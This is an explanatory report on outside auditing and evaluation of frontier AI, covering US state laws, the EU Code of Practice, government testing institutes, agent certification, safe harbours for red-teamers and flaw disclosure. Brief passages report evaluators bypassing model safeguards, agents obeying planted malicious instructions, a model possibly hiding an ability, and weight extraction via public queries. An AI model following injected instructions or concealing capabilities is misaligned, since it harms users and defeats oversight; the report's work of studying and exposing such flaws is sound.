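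The profession also has to grow from a few hundred people. Brundage and colleagues propose graded qualifications with specialisms such as biosecurity, and extra training for academics who already have most of the technical skills. They would also give auditors limited protection from lawsuits. A small firm whose honest report lowers a developer's share price could be sued for far more than its fee, and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. The protection would apply only to auditors who followed good practice, to avoid leaving injured people unable to hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

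### Independent verification organisations

Fathom has turned the idea of a supervised profession into legislation. Under its model, a public authority licenses or designates private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) to assess AI systems. Fathom says in its *Open Letter* that it is funded by philanthropists and does not accept corporate donations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the model "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". This answers one of the main objections that supporters of voluntary cooperation raise against regulation.

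The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced and Fathom sponsored, would have limited developers' liability in return for certification. The state's Attorney General would have designated the private certifying bodies, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time. If one of them had certified an AI product, anyone seeking damages for personal injury or property damage caused by the product would have had to prove intentional misconduct.

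This shield drew opposition from several sides. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The committee also pointed out that a company using a certified product would have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could make its conduct look intentional. Certifiers competing for customers would also have been tempted to lower their standards. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

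The Consumer Attorneys of California made a simpler argument against the shield. They said that a developer can already tell a court it met a certifier's standards if those standards are good, and that meeting bad standards should not defeat an injured person's claim.

Supporters could reply that a voluntary scheme needs some reward, because an audit costs money and exposes weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues see a case for narrow protection when a user deliberately misuses a model and even best practice could not have prevented the misuse. But they warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The self-driving example supports their warning, since certification would have protected a company that had learned of a danger and ignored it.

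In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until it saw evidence to the contrary. This was much weaker protection, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom was still looking for legislators in more states to introduce similar schemes, with some immunity as the incentive.

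### What legislatures have enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance.

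Developers do not have to hire a private auditor under California's scheme. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court weighs it with the other evidence, which is roughly what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do already. California has thus removed the most dangerous part of the original bill, but also most of developers' incentive to take part.

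A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may therefore fall outside the law unless it is part of such an assessment. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own state board will investigate complaints about them.

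Together the two laws create an early version of a supervised profession, but the supervision depends heavily on applications, annual reports and complaints. SB 813 does not provide for routine inspections of audits like those the PCAOB carries out, and it has nothing like the four assurance levels. An earlier draft would have set up a seven-member commission to define both minimum compliance and a more demanding level of safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final law leaves the work to the agency, with advice from working groups.

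OpenAI supported both bills, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

There is a good argument for building the profession before requiring anyone to use it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills that at some stage required hiring an independent auditor, none of which had become law with that requirement. Business groups had called the auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked common procedures and rules of professional conduct. The committee's analysis concludes that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. California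 now has the beginnings of such a framework, so opponents will find that complaint harder to repeat.

Other states have moved more cautiously:

- Virginia's SB 384 began as a licensing scheme for IVOs, according to LegiList's *SB 384* (2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the idea. Fathom (2026) reports that it passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.
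- Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot in which IVOs would assess products against standards set by the state, as Fathom also reports.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would go much further. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to engage one twice a year. The centre could suspend or revoke licences and refer matters to the Attorney General. In July, DLA Piper (2026) still described the proposal as a draft and named Illinois as the only state whose AI law required third-party audits.

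### Certification and insurance for AI agents

While legislators work out who may audit frontier developers, companies have started to certify products built on those developers' models. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The standard covers areas including security, safety, reliability and privacy. According to Schellman, AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic, and AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

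Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting and advisory firms, obtained AIUC-1 certification in May 2026. The process involved thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Fieldguide (2026). Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* adds that testers repeat the technical tests every quarter and that certificates must be renewed every year. Sensiba, an audit firm, reports that AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. These updates and tests are much more frequent than in most certification, which partly addresses configuration drift, although an agent can still change considerably in three months.

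Companies can pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, as Fieldguide has done. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the framework for SOC 2, and accounting firms carry out the examinations. An accountant doing a SOC 2 examination might check whether a software company limits which employees can open client files, while an AIUC-1 tester would try to trick the company's AI agent into revealing those files to a stranger. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, also issues SOC reports, so a customer can get both from one firm. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 certificates to its public STAR registry, where buyers already look up the security credentials of cloud services.

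Private auditors in this market have organised themselves quickly, but public supervision has not kept up. AIUC accredits the auditors who apply its standard, AIUC-1, and also sells insurance. For ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, separate accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. Sensiba, for instance, got its ISO 42001 accreditation from ANAB, a US accreditation body, but its provisional AIUC-1 accreditation from AIUC. Under the PCAOB model, an outside authority would oversee these accreditation decisions.

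Insurance could give companies a reason to be audited even where the law doesn't require it. Some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI from their policies, and others have started to offer specialised cover. They have little data for setting prices, and audit reports would provide some. Insurers could then offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Businesses would look for such models, which would give developers a reason to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to speed this up by deciding quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and by requiring frontier developers that sell to government to carry explicit cover. They also suggest that governments demand audits before buying AI for health care or defence.

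For frontier developers, most of that chain does not yet exist. AIUC-1 applies to agents, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They expect insurance to work best for ordinary operational losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's records, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Commercial pressure is weakest on developers with few or no customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized selling products. Cautious buyers and insurance discounts give such a company little reason to accept an audit.

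## The case for audits required by law and evaluation by governments

California will register AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Supporters of legal mandates want governments to back outside evaluation by requiring audits, testing AI systems themselves, or both.

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first US law to require audits of frontier developers. He argued that without such laws, "a handful of actors" could "evade accountability" and push the costs onto ordinary people, according to the Daily Herald.

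### Why rely on public authority

A law can hold all developers to the same rules, so that a careful one is not at a disadvantage to a rival that skips testing. In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

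A law also makes access harder to withdraw. If developers must be audited every year, a developer that shuts out a critical auditor has to let in another. It can still look for a more lenient auditor, so the requirement helps keep outside audits going but does less to protect any particular auditor. A government institute with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position, because the developer could not replace it.

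Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. Evaluators can better judge whether a model could help a terrorist group make a pathogen if they know what such groups have tried and where they got stuck. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. But Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance. For example, an evaluator can learn a lot by testing how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

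The remaining argument is public accountability, since voters can't remove the board of a private evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that governments, or auditors they appoint, tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive. According to the same research, too much government involvement can make a regime less efficient.

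### What four legal texts require

The EU deals with outside evaluation in a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Three US states have passed laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
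|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois |
| Outside checking | Independent evaluation of new models, with two exceptions; access for outside evaluators after release | Annual independent audit of compliance with the law's framework and reporting rules | No duty to use outsiders; developers must describe how they use them and report how far evaluators were involved | Same as New York |
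| Start date | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | None in the Code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as Illinois | $1 million per violation |

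Only the EU Code calls for outsiders to test models, and only Illinois requires outsiders to audit the company.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it meets its obligations under the Act.

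The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to have "independent external" evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. They also need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience evaluating models and adequate information security. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the drafters considered dropping the requirement, but the final version kept it for most cases.

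One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that has passed a full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already tested might qualify. The exception is a sensible way to save evaluators' scarce time, but like the Frontier Model Forum's approach, it relies on the developer's own tests to show that outside evaluators aren't needed.

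The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. This could happen often, since the field has only a few hundred people. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Developers must justify their use of either exception to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

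Much of the duty depends on the word "appropriate". Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its chains of thought, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition prevents a developer from refusing access merely because it is inconvenient, but it sets no fixed minimum. For example, an evaluator might want to retrain a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability, and the developer might reply that a version without safeguards would answer the question with less risk of theft. Both could claim that the definition supports them. Researchers have since proposed a scale of access levels to make the standard more precise.

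The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That is twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

It also breaks with current practice on what evaluators may publish. OpenAI's contracts require its written approval for publication, and Anthropic has held a veto over some of METR's reviews. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, and they may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These protections cover only evaluators who get access after release, so confidentiality agreements may still restrict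 those who test a model beforehand.

### What the AI Office can do

Under the first draft of the Code, the AI Office might have tested models before release alongside private evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Under the final version, the developer picks the evaluators, explains its choice and sends the AI Office any available reports. The developer must also describe the access it gave the evaluators and how their findings influenced its decision to go ahead.

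The AI Act gives the AI Office the power to demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an interface to the model or its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can also require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall models. No other body discussed here has such a clear legal right to test a frontier model against the developer's wishes.

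The Act obliges developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but it doesn't require outsiders to do this. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, can try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The EU therefore comes closer to holding all developers to the same rules on evaluation in general than on outside evaluation.

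### Illinois: a yearly audit

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result.

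The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

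The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's rules, which mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and avoid misleading statements about risk. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could find that a company ran every biological test its framework promised without judging whether the tests were any good. Brundage and colleagues raise the problem of vague frameworks for private audits, and it therefore applies here too. Illinois also does not license these auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent.

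The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days after the developer receives it. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must explain them as far as it safely can. Even the state's explicit right of access covers only the redacted report. Under another clause, freedom-of-information requests do not cover any unredacted copies that officials hold, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

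The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips its first audit risks a fine of at most $1 million, no more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A company that cared only about money might skip the audit once and pay the fine. Bad publicity and the higher fine for later violations probably deter companies more.

Illinois will accept compliance with a future federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

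### New York and California: disclosure

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the audit. OpenAI calls building a national standard on these laws "reverse federalism".

In New York and California, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against them. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. The disclosure still has some value, because it lets buyers and journalists compare companies, and because a developer can face a fine for a materially misleading statement about its risk management.

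An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators also raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

New York has more room to tighten its rules. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can consider extra reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps make developers publish more about their evaluators, but the law gives it no explicit power to order an audit.

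### The government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI have little of the legal authority that supporters of mandates want. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no regulation to enforce, and CAISI's parent body, NIST, does not regulate AI companies. Both evaluators get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, and the 2026 US framework for testing models before release is voluntary too. Their authority comes mainly from their expertise and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with governments.

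UK AISI's early account of its work describes three tiers of testing, which let it work within the short time before a release:

- Automated tests cover many subjects within a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. They are good at spotting possible problems, but the institute does not draw strong conclusions from them alone.
- If these tests suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend one to two weeks trying to get better performance out of the model, developing new attacks and examining individual successes and failures.
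- For the most serious cases, the institute brings in experts to probe the model at length. It may also run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. This takes several weeks.

The risk is that a simpler test misses something and nobody orders the more thorough one. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how well results at one tier predict results at the next, and it thought the science "too nascent" for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A legal requirement for a government certificate of safety would therefore have depended on something that the most experienced public evaluator did not believe it could provide.

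The institutes have been better at finding faults than at giving assurance. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer ones took its experts hours rather than minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic also made repairs after the two institutes' tests, which fits the same pattern.

CAISI has also tested models without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Private evaluators can test such models too, but a government has more reason to pay for work that no developer has requested.

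### Government, contractors, grantees or companies

A government can oversee evaluation without writing every test itself. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of developing evaluations. Their group includes staff of UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, all of which could gain from public spending on evaluation.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, secure handling, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to build up other evaluators |
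| An institute working with contractors | Specialist skills, classified access, easier oversight | Expensive; takes time to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | More evaluators, repeated tests, room to experiment | Weaker quality control, less public accountability |
| The AI company | Deep expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, little outside oversight |

They suggest first asking who is capable of developing a given test. This depends on money, security clearance, access to the model, and knowledge of the risk and the method. The choice among capable candidates then depends on who would be quickest and whose interests are closest to the public's. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, it matters whether a public body could tell that the candidate's test did not work. Companies can therefore reasonably write tests that others can easily verify.

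In Thurnherr and colleagues' examples, the choice of who should develop a test varies even within one subject. They would have a government institute develop a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because whoever develops it may need classified information and extensive access to the model. For a study of whether a model helps people use publicly available biology, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to produce tests that others can check. They would do the same for cyberattack tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

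They also suggest that institutes negotiate access for private evaluators. A small non-profit could then examine a model without having to please the company that made it, and the government would see the terms of the contract. This would address a main weakness of voluntary cooperation without requiring the government to do all the testing.

### Staff, pace and politics

The objection that governments lack skilled staff is partly right. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code praised the AI Office's staff but said it needed many more, with 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. They noted that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

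The same experts cited UK AISI as proof that a government can recruit well. It hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying much more than government usually does and speeding up its procedures. So the shortage is largely a matter of money and hiring rules, which governments can change. Illinois and New York will also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. Illinois needs no large public staff because it leaves the audits to private firms, but this makes it dependent on a profession that barely exists.

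None of the four texts lists particular tests, so legislators have largely avoided another problem that supporters of voluntary cooperation often raise, which is that rules date quickly. The EU Code requires methods that are at least "state of the art", and its drafters recommended updating it about every two years. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide which developers the law covers.

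The numerical thresholds have held up less well. The EU Code's drafters wrote it for 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Flexible wording also has a drawback, because the developer is the first to decide what is "appropriate" or "reasonably necessary". Regulators can reduce that discretion by issuing guidance, provided they have enough skilled staff to write it.

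The hardest objection to answer is that politics can steer government evaluation. When the UK government renamed its institute in 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's findings on DeepSeek as evidence of American dominance in AI. The findings may be sound, but a government that wants its own companies to win has less reason to publicise their failures. All three state laws also exclude risks from the lawful activities of the federal government, whose use of AI might deserve as much scrutiny as any company's.

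Ministers can also cut an institute's budget. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure", and they recommend supporting a range of independent evaluators with different funding sources. Publishing methods and results would also help outsiders notice if an institute stopped testing for an inconvenient risk.

The Illinois model spreads power more widely. Private auditors examine the developer, and a separately elected Attorney General enforces the law, so a governor who wanted to protect a favoured company could not easily do it alone. But the law lets only the Attorney General sue for penalties, so nobody else can sue under it if that office decides not to act on a damning audit.

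## The case for open outside scrutiny, and against relying on commissioned audits

Under voluntary testing, licensed auditing and government institutes, someone in authority decides who may examine a model. Advocates of open scrutiny want researchers, journalists and people affected by an AI system to be able to test it without permission and publish what they find. They doubt that a developer will choose the evaluator most likely to embarrass it.

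Their evidence comes mainly from an older kind of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, targets adverts or recognises faces. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits of these systems with inspections in fields such as finance and food safety. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and governments. Both papers call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the company it examines, even if it is a separate organisation. By that definition, METR was an internal auditor when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report under a non-disclosure agreement.

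### What outside audits changed

Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' audits had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, two US news organisations, led to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. It also contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its audience-targeting tools for housing adverts. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities.

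Outsiders have also caught a problem that a government evaluator missed. NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues write that NIST therefore overlooked how much more often the software misidentified Asian and African American people than white men, in some cases up to 100 times as often. The gap came to light after Gender Shades, an outside audit of commercial face-analysis systems.

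Academic audits usually changed less. Most diagnosed a problem without asking anyone in particular to fix it. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, while some form of "bias" appeared in about a third. Even well-publicised findings did not always produce lasting change. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing adverts, but later audits found it was still doing so.

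Birhane and colleagues examined three consultancies and found their impact mostly unclear. The comparison with journalists probably overstates the journalists' advantage, because ProPublica and The Markup are among the most prominent outlets in the field, whereas consultants often work in confidence. A private audit that led a company to fix its product might leave no public trace. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goals, target and communication. Their evidence therefore supports naming a specific system and publishing the results more than it supports excluding hired auditors.

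### How an audit can give cover to a weak practice

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a company look accountable without making it accountable. Even an honest audit can have this effect if it covers a narrow question correctly and the company uses the result to suggest something much broader.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled the release of the results and required anyone who wanted to read them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. HireVue said it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the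 Federal Trade Commission, according to Birhane and colleagues.

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, used an accuracy test in a similar way. Raji and colleagues report that it claimed its software made no errors for any demographic group when judged by the ACLU's method. But the main objection to Clearview was that it had collected people's photographs without their consent, which an accuracy test could not address.

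A frontier developer could likewise use a sound evaluation of biological risk to call its model "independently tested", even if nobody outside the company had examined whether the model encourages emotional dependence. The White House timetable makes this easier because auditors are due before the control standards. A company that chooses which problems count also decides much of the result. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats Birhane and colleagues' warning that audits can also reinforce existing imbalances of power.

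Raji and colleagues would keep commissioned audits but have a public board or a central fund choose and pay the auditors, partly because a field experiment found that auditors were more accurate when the firm they examined did not pay them. Much of this resembles the supervised profession that Brundage and colleagues propose, but Raji and colleagues put more weight on letting journalists, law firms and public interest groups qualify as auditors, on a national system for reporting harms, and on a public register with at least a summary of every audit.

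### Lessons from software security

These reforms would take years. Two proposals that could be adopted sooner come from software security, where outsiders have been reporting flaws to companies for about 30 years. Under "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a researcher privately tells the company about a flaw and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and some pay them.

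Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence held in October 2024 on how far AI could copy this system. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test companies' software for weaknesses, said that his old job had clear rules about whom to tell and when, but in AI he just wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in the interface through which other companies use a model also affects their products, and nobody had settled who should be told about it.

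Security speakers thought the two fields were much alike. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. The comparison is harder for the other half. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence pointed out that AI systems are probabilistic, so it is hard to identify a harm precisely or find its cause. A faulty password check fails the same way every time until someone patches it, but a model might give a dangerous answer only once in fifty attempts. After its developer trains it to refuse, a slightly different question might still draw out the dangerous answer.

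Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections for security testing need to expand to cover research into bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) similarly criticizes Congress for encouraging companies to protect security researchers but not AI safety researchers.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

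A tester has to ask a model for hate speech to find out whether it will produce any, and doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close the tester's account or even sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

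The paper details only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. After he showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Each suspension cost him the fee he had paid, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Its terms also warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

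The wider effect is harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder tests than they thought necessary, or shared serious findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with each other and with colleagues. As they admit, it leaves out people who decided not to test at all, so it may understate the problem.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks developers for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour. The company would promise not to sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure policy. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research and treat the work as authorised under US computer-crime law. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could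 not be the sole judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic then kept for themselves under their own policies. Its promise would not prevent criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the tester's account. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could explain each suspension, offer an appeal with independent review and restore accounts it closed by mistake.

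One worry is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, which can be judged afterwards. Judging afterwards works well for lawsuits, which can wait for evidence, but less well for account access, because a developer that sees a user asking for malware has to decide at once whether to block them. Advance approval solves this problem, but researchers would again need permission, though from a university rather than the developer.

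Developers have only partly adopted the proposal. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the 2024 findings, none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection. After seeing a draft, OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. This is still the best-documented change by a frontier developer.

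HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for others, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to HackerOne, it covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests for unintended outputs. CyberScoop reports that companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does, and that these companies can advertise this on their HackerOne profile. Each company decides whether to adopt it. Anthropic already receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, so it would not need a new system to adopt the safe harbour. The EU Code's ban on retaliation gives evaluators of released models some similar protection.

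### Reporting flaws that many models share

A safe harbour protects testers but does not establish where they should send their findings, which matters because the same attack can work on several developers' models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a counterpart to software disclosure that would cover flaws in AI models more generally.

Two years later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted to alert every affected company therefore had to identify them all and fill in a different form for each.

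Longpre and colleagues built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It requires only six fields, but adds others depending on the reporter's answers. Their sample report concerns a researcher who recovered part of a commercial model's secret weights by sending queries through its public interface:

| Part of the form | Entry in the sample report |
|---|---|
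| Has the flaw already caused harm? | Yes |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| System | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Severity and prevalence | High; uncommon |
| Who is affected | Developers and organisations |
| Plan to publish | Yes, within 1 to 30 days |
| Where to disclose it | OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws |

If the third answer had been yes, the form would have stopped the report and directed the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing such material, even as evidence, can be a crime. The first answer is debatable, since the researcher seems to have taken the weights only to show that it was possible. Whoever receives a report will still need to check how the reporter classified the flaw.

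The software then uses the answers to suggest recipients. It suggests OpenAI because of the model's name, and a body such as the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with shared flaws, because of the security risk. If two other developers' interfaces had the same weakness, the researcher could add both and send everyone the same machine-readable file. The researcher must still know or guess who else is affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to avoid this, in which a disclosure centre labels each report and organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. For example, Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to everything that affects cybersecurity.

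OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and the AI platform Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues say several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. But agreeing to receive reports does not commit a company to fixing the flaws by any particular date. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

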